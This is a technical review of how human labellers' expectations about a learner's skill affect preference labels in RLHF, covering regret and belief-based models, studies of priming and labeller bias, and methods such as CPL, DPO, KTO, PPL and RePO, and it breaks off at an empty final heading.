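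Suppose the learner loses 4 points for travel time on the cliff road, 10 on the valley road, and a further 100 if it falls. A labeller compares two clips that show only the turn at the fork, one towards the cliff and one towards the valley.

| Driver the labeller imagines | Value of the cliff road | Value of the valley road | Chance that the labeller prefers the cliff road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never falls | −4 | −10 | 99.8% |
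| Falls on 2% of cliff trips | −6 | −10 | 98% |
| Falls on 6% | −10 | −10 | 50% |
| Falls on 10% | −14 | −10 | 2% |

Both clips start at the fork, so the baseline V^b cancels. The preference still depends on b, because b also determines how much better one turn is than the other.

The belief matters less when clips show more of the trip. If falls come from the driver's steering and there is no discounting, the values of the states in between cancel, as they do for regret, leaving only the rewards and the values of the two end points. Two complete, safe trips have the same start and end, so the formula scores the cliff road 6 points higher however clumsy the labeller thinks the driver is. A real labeller might still choose the valley road because they are thinking of the next trip. Dandekar and colleagues point out that the longer path is the better choice if preferring the shorter one would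 produce a driver who slips.

### Which belief should a labeller have?

Dandekar and colleagues argue that labellers should have in mind the best policy that training can actually reach rather than a perfect one. By the same argument, they shouldn't judge by the learner's present ability. Suppose a driver now falls on 20% of cliff trips but will fall on 2% after training. The cliff road is worth −24 to the driver now and −6 after training, so the labeller should prefer it to the valley road despite the driver's current record.

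This requires the labeller to predict the result of training that depends on their own labels. For example, a driver may need practice on the cliff road to become safe there, but would get very little if the labels favoured the valley road.

The paper also gives a limit on how much a mistaken belief can cost. If the labeller's belief and the ideal belief disagree by at most δ, the trained policy loses at most

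δ / (1 − γ)

δ is the most that a wrongly favoured action falls short of the right one, judged by the ideal belief. A learner that gives up δ at every step loses δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which adds up to the limit, δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this is 100 times δ, so a δ of half a point allows a loss of 50 points.

The proof assumes a tabular learner, which stores a separate choice for every state, so a label about one state can't change the learner's behaviour in another. It also assumes that labellers compare single actions and always pick the one they think is better. In practice, the learner is usually a neural network, and labellers often compare longer stretches of behaviour and make mistakes.

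### A gap in the proof

Let π₁ be the policy that training produces from labels based on the ideal belief, and π₂ the policy it produces from the labeller's actual belief. In state s they choose actions a₁ and a₂. The difference in their values splits into two parts:

V^π₁(s) − V^π₂(s) = [Q^π₁(s,a₁) − Q^π₁(s,a₂)] + [Q^π₁(s,a₂) − Q^π₂(s,a₂)]

The first bracket is the value lost by one wrong choice. The second is the value lost by later wrong choices, which is at most γ times the largest difference in value at any state. If the first bracket never exceeds δ, the limit follows. But δ comes from the ideal belief, and the proof replaces Q^π₁ with the Q of that belief. This is safe if the ideal belief is an accurate forecast of the policy that training produces, but it can fail otherwise.

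Suppose a van can stop at a depot for 1 point or drive on to a junction, where one exit earns 10 points and the other earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.9. A labeller who imagines that the van takes the good exit 12% of the time values driving on at 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and so prefers driving on. Another labeller, who imagines 10%, values driving on at 0.9 and prefers the depot.

At the junction itself, both labellers prefer the good exit, so both sets of labels teach the van to take it every time. The first van drives on and earns 9 after discounting, while the second stops at the depot and earns 1. By the first labeller's values, the depot was only 0.08 worse than driving on, which gives a limit of 0.8. The actual loss is 8. (Using the full difference between the two beliefs, 0.18, raises the limit only to 1.8.)

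The first labeller's belief is ideal in the sense that their labels produce the best possible van. But the belief is a poor forecast of that van, which takes the good exit every time. If we require the ideal belief to be the trained policy, this example no longer counts against the proof, and the limit holds.

With that requirement, the result covers fewer interesting cases. A tabular learner with correct labels for every state can learn the optimal policy unless it has a limitation that training can't fix, such as a motor that slips on one move in ten. Without such a limitation, the ideal belief is that the learner is perfect, and the advice to labellers is the same under the belief-based model and the regret model. With one, the advice differs. Neural networks often have other limitations, such as confusing two similar bends in the road, but these violate the tabular assumption.

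### When assuming perfection worked better

Dandekar and colleagues also ran simulations on a grid, varying both the learner's true noise level and the level a simulated labeller believed it had. Labellers who assumed a perfect learner often produced worse policies than those with a realistic belief. But when the true noise was 0.1, assuming a perfect learner gave a return of 3.11, more than twice the 1.47 from the accurate belief.

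If the theory's assumptions held exactly, no labels could produce a better policy than those based on the ideal belief. But a labeller can know the learner's error rate and still imagine the wrong policy. They might correctly expect one slip in ten, yet picture a driver who keeps to the edge of the cliff when the trained driver would move a lane away. They would then be too pessimistic about the cliff road. Too few labels or chance variation between training runs could also explain the result. So the simulations support the claim that perfection is often the wrong assumption, but they don't show that labellers always do better when they know the learner's error rate.

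### Priming people to expect safe or unsafe driving

The simulated labellers were built to follow the belief-based model. To find out whether real people's preferences depend on their beliefs, Dandekar and colleagues ran a study with driving videos. They recruited 259 people, kept 146, and analysed 46 in each of three groups. They primed one group to expect a safe driver and another to expect an unsafe one, and did not prime the third. They analysed only the answers that participants gave with the highest confidence.

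The three groups differed overall (p = 0.033), and the two primed groups differed from each other (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta between the primed groups was 0.31, which means that a random person from the higher-scoring group would outscore a random person from the other about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. With 46 people per group, the plausible range for delta is wide, roughly 0.1 to 0.5. Multiplying the p-value of 0.015 by three, to correct for the three possible pairs of groups, gives 0.045, which is still below 0.05.

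Neither primed group differed reliably from the unprimed group, so the study doesn't show whether the safe prime made people more trusting, the unsafe prime made them more wary, or both. If each prime had half the total effect, a study of this size would detect either one only about a quarter of the time, so this result isn't strong evidence against the theory.

The confidence filter is a bigger problem. Participants stated their confidence after the priming, which could have affected how sure they felt. Removing guesses should make a real effect easier to see, but this filter could also create a false one. Suppose half of each primed group prefers the risky option. In the group expecting a safe driver, 60% of those who prefer the risky option are very confident, compared with 40% of those who prefer the cautious option. In the other group, these figures are reversed. Among the very confident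 answers, the risky option then gets 60% in the first group and 40% in the second, although both groups made the same choices overall.

Even then, the priming would have changed how strongly people held their preferences. But most RLHF datasets also include hesitant answers, and the effect across all answers could be much smaller. The researchers also excluded 44% of the people they recruited, which could bias the comparison if the priming affected who was excluded.

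The difference may also arise because thinking about unsafe driving makes people more cautious in general, whatever they believe about the driver they are judging. An experimenter could test this by priming people with a different driver and telling them that it is unrelated to the one they will judge.

Still, the study improves on the dog experiment in one respect, because it varied what people expected without giving them a learner to train. It is moderate evidence that expectations can affect confident preferences between driving behaviours, but only weak evidence about how much expectations matter in everyday labelling.

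### Would the same thing happen with language models?

Apparently no one has published a similar test with people who compare a language model's answers for training. The belief-based model predicts no effect when a whole answer counts as a single step, because Q^b is then the reward for that answer, whatever the labeller thinks of the language model's abilities.

The prediction is different for a model that works through many steps. Suppose a labeller compares two half-finished attempts to repair a program. In one, the model has started rewriting a whole module; in the other, it has patched a single line. The rewrite is better if the model can finish it, but otherwise it may leave the program more broken than before. A labeller who remembers how earlier models lost track during long tasks may prefer the patch, while one who has seen the latest models may prefer the rewrite.

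The closest experiment on expectations about language models measured people's impressions of a model, not their preferences between answers. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models to use. Participants first read a page with the model's supposed name, release year and ability scores. The page was accurate for a third of participants, described a stronger model for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest.

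Before using the model, people who had read an inflated description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those who had read an understated one rated it at 4.79 (p = 0.0009). Morabito and colleagues did not correct their p-values for multiple tests, but this one would stay below 0.05 after a correction for 50 tests.

Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write to an employer and invent funny acronyms. The difference in ratings shrank but did not disappear, even though two-thirds of the people given inflated descriptions were using the weakest models and two-thirds of those given understated descriptions were using the strongest. The model's real ability affected the quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5, but the descriptions had no detectable effect on it.

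These beliefs did affect how people worked with the model. On the acronym task, people who expected a strong model sent more and shorter messages, mostly instructions, and submitted text closer to the model's own wording. Those who expected a weak model worked with it more collaboratively. Labellers who write their own prompts might therefore judge different answers depending on what they expect, even if their standards stay the same. But the acronym task always came last, so the larger effect there may have come from the time people had already spent with the model.

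People's opinions of the model changed most when it exceeded or fell short of their expectations, or when working with it affected their confidence. The quality of their finished work did not predict the change. These are correlations, and someone who has come to like a model may be more likely to say that it met their expectations.

Participants in the dog experiment tended to praise a mediocre step more when the dog had a bad reputation, whereas here people gave a model higher ratings when it had a good reputation. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the first group judged a step and the second judged the model as a whole. A labeller could think highly of a model and still mark down an answer because they expected better from it.

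There is more direct evidence that beliefs about who wrote a text affect judgements of it. In Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues' *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), raters could not tell unlabelled human and AI texts apart, but they preferred texts marked "Human Generated" by a score of over 30%, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found a smaller bias of 13.7 percentage points among 556 people judging literary passages. Thirteen AI models showed a bias of 34.3 points on the same task, so replacing human labellers with AI would not necessarily remove such effects.

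However, people may value human writing for reasons unrelated to ability. The bias also has no obvious effect when labellers compare two answers they know are both from AI. It could matter if a dataset mixes human and AI answers and labellers know, or think they know, which is which.

### Beliefs that change over months

Labellers who see many of a model's answers will form opinions about what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) describes this with a "human generalization function", a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another. Someone who sees a model solve a simple sum, for instance, may expect it to solve similar ones. The paper gives a case where a model that is better on every question makes more errors in use, because people's expectations lead them to rely on it for the wrong questions.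 Labellers who watch a model improve could misjudge its abilities in the same way, since progress on the tasks they see may not carry over to others.

Labellers may also be wrong about what the AI has already done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) studies evaluators who misunderstand an AI's behaviour in complex tasks, and proposes modelling their beliefs to interpret their feedback. For example, a labeller may approve a program because they think the AI tested it when it did not. That label would be misleading even if the labeller knew exactly what the AI could do.

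The Chatbot Arena votes cover a long enough period for such beliefs to change, but the voters didn't know which models they were judging. Chen and colleagues also had no record of which other AI systems each voter had used. Within the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to reject both answers in a given vote. This could be an effect of experience, but people who vote often may have been more demanding from the start.

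The arrival of stronger models did not have a consistent effect either. The share of rejections rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o appeared on the site, but fell by 1.3 points when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo did. The average strength of the site's models rose almost in a straight line over the period (its correlation with the date was 0.99), so the effect of better AI on the votes can't be separated from that of anything else that changed steadily over the same months.

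People's preferences can also shift without any apparent link to a learner's ability. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) trained AI models on people's answers from one session and tested them on later answers. For some participants, the models' predictions got worse over time in three out of four settings. So if labellers' choices changed during months of work on an improving model, we would need a comparison group working on an unchanged model to know whether the improvement caused the change.

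## What does a model trained on such labels actually learn?

If people compare regret, as the delivery-game experiments suggest, an algorithm that assumes they compare partial returns will still train without any sign of trouble. It looks for a number g for every action in every state, so that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σg_A − Σg_B)

fits the labels as closely as possible. This formula is the same under both models of preference, but g means something different under each. If labellers compare partial returns, the best-fitting g is the reward function. If they compare regret, it is the advantage under the optimal policy, A*, because regret is that advantage with the sign reversed.

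In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) study what happens when developers mistake g for a reward and train a learner to maximise its sum. They find that the mistake does little harm if the fit is exact, but that a small error can keep the learner from ever finishing its task.

### An exact advantage works well as a reward

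The agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away gets a true reward of −1 whichever way it moves, so it has to discover through trial and error that some steps bring the end closer. The advantage already contains this information. A step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, and a step away has −2, because the agent wastes that step and another to undo it.

Maximising the sum of these advantages leads to the same behaviour as maximising the true reward. When outcomes are certain and there is no discounting,

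A*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V*(next state) − V*(s)

Over a whole episode, the values of the states in between cancel, and the total is the true return minus V*(start). The same amount is subtracted from every route with the same start, so the best route stays the best. This is a case of reward shaping, which adds hints to a reward without changing which policies are optimal.

The best action in every state has an advantage of exactly 0 and all others are negative, so a learner that uses the advantage as its reward never needs to look ahead, and the discount factor makes no difference. Knox and colleagues tested this with Q-learning on 100 small grid tasks. Q-learning was faster with a fitted advantage than with the true reward, and faster still with the exact advantage (p < 0.00003 for both comparisons). But this training is unnecessary because the learner could just take the action with the highest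 advantage in each state.

### Labels that measure against a worse learner

The cancelling argument also holds when the baseline isn't optimal. If people judge against some other fixed policy π, the advantages along a route add up to the true return minus V^π(start), so the best route is still the same. In this case, treating the advantage as a reward can work better than taking the action with the highest advantage.

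In the earlier example, a van can stop at a depot for 1 point or drive on to a junction, where one exit earns 10 points and the other nothing, with a discount factor of 0.9. Labellers might judge its actions against a van that always stops at the depot and, if it reached the junction, would take the good exit 10% of the time. Stopping then has an advantage of 0, driving on has −0.1, and the good exit has +9. A learner that picks the action with the highest advantage in each state stops at the depot. A learner that adds up discounted advantages gets −0.1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8 for driving on and taking the good exit, more than the 0 for stopping, so it correctly drives on.

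This works only if every label uses the same baseline. Labels collected at different stages of training subtract different values of V, and a single fitted function can't cancel them all.

### How a small error can keep an episode going

In practice g is an estimate, and the labels don't fully determine it. As with the delivery data, adding the same constant to g at every step doesn't change any predicted choice between clips of equal length, even if people judge by regret.

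Suppose the fitted advantages in the goal task are all 1.1 too high. A step towards the goal now gives a reward of 1.1 and a step away gives −0.9, so going forward and back gives a total of 0.2. The agent can repeat this forever, whereas walking to the goal gives 5.5 and then nothing more. This is a positive reward cycle, like the ones people created when they trained dogs in the garden, but here it comes from the fitting procedure rather than from any mistake by the labellers.

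An error in the other direction can make a learner end the episode too soon. For example, suppose a robot should patrol a building indefinitely, where patrolling has an advantage of 0 and leaving, which ends the episode, has an advantage of −5. If the fitted values are 0.1 too low, the robot gets −0.1 at every step it patrols but only a single −5.1 if it leaves, so it leaves. In both examples, a learner that takes the action with the highest fitted advantage behaves correctly, because adding a constant to every value doesn't change which action is highest.

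Knox and colleagues therefore predicted that the direction of the bias would depend on the loop with the highest total under the fitted function. If that total is positive, a learner that maximises the sum will never end the episode. If it is negative, the learner will end the episode as soon as doing so gives the highest sum. This bias hurts when the optimal policy does the opposite, and can help when the optimal policy does the same.

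They compared the two kinds of learner in 1,080 runs. These covered 90 small grid tasks with 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons, clips of one or two steps, and labels with or without noise. In 1,005 runs the two performed equally well. Of the 75 with a difference, 73 fitted the prediction, and in the other two both learners were close to optimal. (The paper's summary table lists the winners the other way round from the reasoning in its text, which is probably a misprint.)

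The error rarely mattered in these tasks, but when it did, its direction was predictable. The prediction is less useful to a developer, because making it requires knowing the best loop under the fitted function and whether the task should end. Knox and colleagues could not explain what makes that loop positive or negative.

A partial remedy, similar to the one that helped with the delivery data, is to include clips that continue past the end of the task, where the agent earns nothing. In 30 grid tasks, this moved the highest fitted advantage in each state closer to zero, its correct value, but not all the way there. The text and a figure caption contradict each other about which kind of learner performed better as a result.

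Developers could also subtract the highest fitted value in each state, which makes the best action worth exactly 0. This removed every difference between the two learners in the 90 tasks. Even so, Knox and colleagues advise against it because it could change the optimal policy if labellers were actually comparing partial returns. All the labels in these experiments were synthetic and generated to follow the regret model, so the results assume that people judge by regret, which the experiments did not test.

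### Why the baseline drops out for two answers to one prompt

When developers train chatbots with RLHF, they usually treat each reply as a complete task, even if the conversation continues. This amounts to setting the discount factor to zero, a choice that Knox and colleagues say nobody has explained. They point out that the choice would be harmless if labellers judged by regret. The reward model's score would then be an advantage, which already accounts for the rest of the conversation, so picking the highest-scoring reply would be correct without any change to the code.

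For the question of moving standards, what matters is that labellers compare two answers to the same prompt. Write s for the prompt and a and b for the answers. Under any policy,

A(s,a) − A(s,b) = [Q(s,a) − V(s)] − [Q(s,b) − V(s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

The baseline V(s) depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. If the task ends with the answer, Q is the reward for that answer, so the comparison depends only on the two rewards.

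Suppose two answers to a prompt are worth 7 and 5. An early model averages 4 on this prompt, so the answers have advantages of 3 and 1. A later model averages 8, so the same answers have advantages of −1 and −3. The gap is 2 in both cases, so the formula predicts that labellers choose the first answer 88% of the time. Developers who collect only such comparisons don't need to know which policy the labellers had in mind, as long as the labellers apply the same baseline to both answers.

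There are three common situations in which the baseline or the policy behind it still matters.

In the first case, the labeller rates each answer separately and gives a thumbs-up to any with a positive advantage. This labeller would approve both answers early on and reject both later, so a model fitted to the pooled ratings would be trained on both good and bad labels for the same answers.

Comparisons from different starting points have a similar problem. Suppose a labeller compares a piece of code worth 7 with a poem worth 6. If the learner averages 4 on both tasks, the code has the higher advantage (3 against 2). If the learner has since improved to 8 at coding but not at poetry, the code's advantage falls to −1, below the poem's 2. Clips from robots and games often start in different states, so this can happen even when no one intends to compare different tasks.

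In conversations and agent tasks, V(s) cancels, but Q can change as the model improves, as it did for the roads along the cliff and through the valley. For example, an assistant might be able to answer a vague request immediately, for a result worth 6, or ask a clarifying question first. Asking leads to a result worth 9 if the assistant uses the reply well and 3 if it doesn't. An early model that uses the reply well 20% of the time has a Q of 4.2 for asking, while a later model that does so 90% of the time has a Q of 8.4. Labellers who judge by what the current model would do next would prefer the question 14% of the time at first and 92% later.

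### Five methods that skip the reward model

Several methods train a policy directly on judgements, without fitting a reward first. Each must assume something about what people judge, and few of their tests used labels from people.

| Method | Score for an action or answer | What it assumes people judge | Labels in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive preference learning (CPL) | α log π(a\|s) | Departure from the best decisions | Mostly synthetic, with a small test on human comparisons |
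| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | β log [π(a\|s) / π_ref(a\|s)] | Total reward of a complete answer | Human comparisons, for the study below |
| Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) | The log ratio in DPO, minus a moving reference point | Gain or loss against what the model usually writes | Human and AI comparisons, split into good and bad marks |
| Policy-labelled preference learning (PPL) | Q^μ(s,a) − V*(s) | How far the learner in the clip falls short of the best | Synthetic |
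| Regret-based preference optimisation (RePO) | The same idea for steps of an answer, with a penalty for leaving π_ref | The same, including how the answer would continue | Synthetic pairs, and right or wrong answers |

Here π is the policy being trained, π_ref is the model it started from, and μ is the policy that produced a sample. The constants α and β set the scale.

### Contrastive preference learning

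CPL turns the regret model into a training method. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use a version of reinforcement learning that pays the learner a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. In that setting the best policy and its advantage contain the same information:

A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s)

Putting this into the regret model gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σγ^t α log π_A − Σγ^t α log π_B)

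where log π_A stands for the log-probabilities of the actions in segment A, γ is the discount factor and t counts the steps. Developers can fit the policy to this formula directly, by making the actions in preferred segments more likely than those in rejected ones. With unlimited labels that follow the regret model, CPL recovers the optimal policy.

It also avoids the arbitrary constant. The probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the fit can't raise all the advantages together. But actions that appear in no clip remain a problem. Hejna and colleagues give an example with three actions, in which labellers compare only the first two and choose each equally often. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these labels perfectly, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which mostly takes an action nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the rejected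 segment less weight, so that the policy gains from staying close to the recorded actions.

The main tests used six simulated robot-arm tasks, with labels from a trained program that estimated regret. On state data with one comparison per pair of clips, CPL beat the earlier methods in five of the six tasks. When learning from images, CPL trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for a method that fits a reward, and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

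CPL had mixed results with human labels on simulated walking and hopping robots, with 100 or 500 comparisons per dataset. It scored 109 on one hopping dataset, where the reward-based methods scored 87 and 89, but only 48 on one walking dataset, where those methods scored 72 and 77. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labels for that walking dataset don't follow regret, because one person made them using rules planned in advance. They may be right, but then the test is weak evidence of how ordinary labellers choose. The researchers also trained a model to predict the human choices and used it to label more pairs, so CPL learned mostly from that model's predictions.

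CPL assumes that the baseline is optimal. If the labels were instead measured against the unskilled van, CPL would treat the advantages as a policy and favour stopping at the depot. Some later methods also assume an optimal baseline. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), for example, cites the same evidence for regret and starts from CPL's formula.

### Why DPO learns an advantage too

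DPO assumes nothing about regret, yet it also produces an advantage function. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show this by treating an answer as a series of decisions, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). For the best policy under a penalty for straying from π_ref,

β log [π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V*(next state) − V*(s)

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage of a token. When the advantages are summed over a complete answer, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the answer's total reward minus V*(prompt). V*(prompt) also cancels when labellers compare two answers to the same prompt, which leaves the ordinary DPO formula.

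Even if the labellers judged each answer by its total reward rather than by regret, DPO still turns their judgements into advantages for individual tokens. "Optimal" here means optimal for the reward that best explains the labels, and that reward may differ from what people want.

In one example, Rafailov and colleagues took a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. A model trained with DPO on people's comparisons of whole summaries gave the false words distinctly different scores but scored the rest almost the same. This suggests that the model had learned which parts of an answer lead to a bad label. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is a handful of examples, not a measured success rate.

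The derivation holds only if both answers start from the same prompt and run to the end. If a labeller compares unfinished answers, the formula still contains V* at the point where each answer stops, and DPO has no term for it. Conversations are harder still, because the model doesn't control the user's replies. Rafailov and colleagues leave conversations and agent tasks to future work.

### A reference point that moves with the model

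Cancellation doesn't work for thumbs-up data because each rating covers only one answer. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, which holds that people judge an outcome against a reference point and weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size.

If labellers felt this way about answers, even comparisons would depend partly on the baseline. In the example with answers worth 7 and 5, both are gains for the early model and losses for the later one. With Kahneman and Tversky's typical figures, the perceived gap between the answers grows from 1.6 for the early model to 3.7 for the later one, and the predicted share of people who choose the better answer rises from 84% to 98%. The preferred answer stays the same, but a reward model fitted to the later labels would assign the two answers a larger gap in quality.

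KTO takes the model's log ratio for an answer, r = log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)], and compares it with a reference point z₀. For answers with good and bad marks respectively, it maximises

σ(β(r − z₀)) and σ(β(z₀ − r))

The reference point, z₀, is the average of r over the current model's own answers. It starts at zero, when the model is identical to π_ref, and rises as the model moves away from it. An answer that has become 7.4 times as likely has an r of 2, which is a gain when z₀ is 0 but a loss when z₀ is 3. Constantly sampling new answers would be slow, so KTO estimates z₀ by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

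KTO's reference point, z₀, resembles the moving baseline in people's feedback, but it only affects how strongly each mark changes the model. Marks have the most effect on answers near z₀ and less on those far from it. Whatever the value of z₀, training makes an answer with a good mark more likely and one with a bad mark less likely. If a labeller praised a mediocre answer because the model used to be worse, KTO would keep reinforcing that answer after the labeller had stopped approving of it. Correcting for this would require the labeller's standard at the time of the mark, which KTO doesn't record.

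Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. Removing the reference point lowered KTO's score to 49.5%, so most of its lead over DPO on that test must have come from something else.

The data also avoided the difficulty with thumbs-up labels, because most of it consisted of comparisons. The researchers marked each preferred answer as good and each rejected one as bad, so a bad mark meant "worse than the other answer", whatever standard the labeller had for answers in general. In one test they kept only one answer per prompt, and the model trained with KTO still beat the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO on the full pairs. The margins of error were about 4 points, and the marks still came from comparisons. None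 of these results show how well KTO works when people give thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels while a model improves.

Comparing two answers cancels out the effect of a moving standard, but it also removes any sign of whether either answer was acceptable. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ only by an amount added equally to every answer for a given prompt, they predict identical choices between answers but can still differ in how good people would find each answer.

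### Recording which policy produced each sample

PPL tries to handle behaviour from learners of different ability by keeping a record of who did what. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that CPL judges every clip as if an optimal learner would carry on from it. They measure regret against what the learner in the clip would actually achieve:

regret = V*(s) − Q^μ(s,a)

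In the earlier example of the two roads, the best driver never falls and takes the cliff road, so V* at the fork is −4. The valley road is worth −10, and the cliff road is worth −14 to a driver who falls on 10% of trips.

| Turn at the fork | Score under CPL | Score under PPL |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the cliff, by a driver who never falls | 0 | 0 |
| Towards the cliff, by a driver who falls on 10% of trips | 0 | −10 |
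| Towards the valley | −6 | −6 |

If labellers favour the cliff road for the skilled driver and the valley road for the clumsy one, CPL receives contradictory labels. An algorithm that has no information about the two drivers might treat the contradiction as chance, as if the cliff road were sometimes icy. Cho and colleagues call this likelihood mismatch. Both labels fit a single set of rewards once each clip identifies its driver.

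PPL can't observe Q^μ directly, so it writes the score in terms of policies:

Q^μ(s,a) − V*(s) = α [log π*(a|s) − D(μ, π*)]

D is the total disagreement between the learner in the clip and the best policy over the states that follow, with later states discounted. PPL estimates D from the rest of the clip. If D is zero, the formula reduces to CPL's.

Cho and colleagues tested PPL on the same six robot-arm tasks, using clips from policies with success rates of 20% and 50%. With one comparison per clip, the average success rate after training was 66% for PPL, 40% for CPL, and 58% for a method that first fits a reward. PPL also led CPL by 72% to 51% when all the clips came from the same kind of policy, so most of its lead can't come from telling good and bad learners apart. The correction may still help whenever that one policy is far from optimal.

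A better test of the records is to remove them, which the researchers did by replacing each policy with an imaginary one that would always take the recorded actions. Performance fell only slightly on the uniform data but much more on the mixed data, as expected from their argument.

All these labels came from a program's estimates of regret. When people do the labelling, PPL assumes they know how the learner in the clip would continue. The belief-based model assumes less, because it uses the policy the labeller imagines. If a labeller thinks a skilled driver is clumsy, PPL would interpret the label wrongly because it relies on a record of who was actually driving.

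### Regret for steps in an answer

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply the same formula to language models. They argue that people judge a half-finished solution by imagining how it will continue and what else the model could have written. Their method, RePO, adds to DPO's score a term that compares the rest of the answer under the new model and under the model that wrote it.

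The experiments used two small Qwen models, trained on about 16,000 synthetic preference pairs, and other AI models judged the results. RePO clearly beat DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the larger model won 60.1% of comparisons after RePO and 44.5% after DPO. But KTO reached 63.9% without recording any policy. With the larger model, KTO also beat RePO on all five mathematics tests, where the labels only showed whether a solution was correct.

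A version of RePO that treats each answer as the only one its author could have written did about as well as the full method on several tests. This makes RePO easier to use on old datasets, where nobody knows which model wrote each answer. It also weakens the case that RePO works because of the record of the policy.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues cut the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and added training pairs that marked the complete versions as preferred. DPO's score on school mathematics rose from 72.6% to 77.7% with these pairs, while RePO's stayed at about 80%. They conclude that RePO already has a human-like tendency to mark down unfinished work. The experiment shows that RePO gains little from the extra pairs, but no person judged an unfinished solution in it. No one has yet tested whether labellers imagine the continuation that RePO assumes or one based on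 an older and weaker model.

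## When can old labels be reused, and when are fresh ones needed?

Human labels are expensive, so a team that paid for 100,000 of them last year would like to reuse them for this year's model. That can be unwise if the new model does things that nobody judged last year, which leaves a gap in coverage. It can also be unwise if people's standards have changed since then, because an old label and a new one no longer mean the same thing. Either problem can occur without the other.

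### How pooled ratings can favour the worse action

The three actions with Q-values of 0, 5 and 10 show how a changing standard affects stored ratings. Suppose a trainer's ratings match the advantage exactly. The learner takes 1,000 steps early in training, when it mostly picks the worst action, and another 500 later in training, when it mostly picks the best.

| Action | Early ratings | Late ratings | Average of all ratings |
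|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 900 at −0.5 | None | −0.5 |
| Middle | 100 at +4.5 | 50 at −4.5 | +1.5 |
| Best | None | 450 at +0.5 | +0.5 |

A reward model fitted to the pooled ratings gives the middle action the highest score, and a learner that maximises this score will go back to it. The trainer made no mistakes, since each rating was right for the learner at the time. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the averages would stay the same. The middle action scores highest whenever early steps outnumber late ones by more than 1.25 to 1.

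The team could throw away the early ratings. The reward model would then rank the best action above the middle one, but it would have no evidence that the worst action is bad, because the later learner never takes that action and only the early ratings cover it. Discarding labels whose meaning is outdated can therefore leave some actions with no labels.

Comparisons between actions in the same state avoid the problem, because the baseline cancels. In the early data, the middle action beats the worst by 5 points, and in the late data, the best beats the middle by 5. A model fitted to both batches ranks all three correctly, although nobody compared the best action with the worst. The old comparisons are worth keeping because neither batch covers all three actions.

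For the pooled ratings to reverse the order of the actions, the trainer's standard must also change a lot as the learner improves. In the dog experiment, a mixture of two baselines, the current policy and the optimal one, fitted people's feedback better than the current policy alone. If the trainer in our example gave the two baselines equal weight, the pooled averages would be −1.75 for the middle action and +0.25 for the best, which is the right order. With 1,000 early steps and 500 late ones, the order reverses only if the current policy gets more than five-sixths of the weight. With a much larger share of early steps, a little over five-ninths is enough. Nobody has measured these weights well enough to say how often the order reverses in real datasets.

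### Behaviour that the old labels don't cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure coverage by how much more likely a new policy makes an answer than the policy that wrote the stored answers:

π_new(answer) / π_old(answer)

If the old model gave a certain kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts and the new model gives it half the time, the ratio of the new probability to the old is 500. A reward model that scores this kind of answer wrongly can still fit the old data almost perfectly, but it will score half of the new model's answers wrongly.

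Song and colleagues prove that DPO and similar methods, which train only on stored pairs, can't guarantee a good policy unless the ratio is limited for every policy the model might learn. Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs this limit only for policies close to the starting one. Like CPL, DPO can put most of its probability on an answer C that nobody has judged if labellers compare only answers A and B. A reinforcement learning algorithm samples its own answers, so if it raised the probability of C from 1 in 10,000 to 0.8, it would soon produce C and be penalised for making it 8,000 times as likely as before.

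This penalty requires fresh answers but no fresh labels. HyPO, a method by Song and colleagues, therefore applies DPO's formula to stored comparisons and samples new answers only to calculate the penalty. It beat DPO at summarising Reddit posts and on general chat tests.

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found that reward models also become less accurate on prompts and answers unlike those in their training data. They were overconfident about slightly different answers, though their confidence matched their accuracy well on very different ones. This is a problem for RLHF because a policy that changes gradually will produce the slightly different answers first.

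### What repeated rounds of labelling have shown

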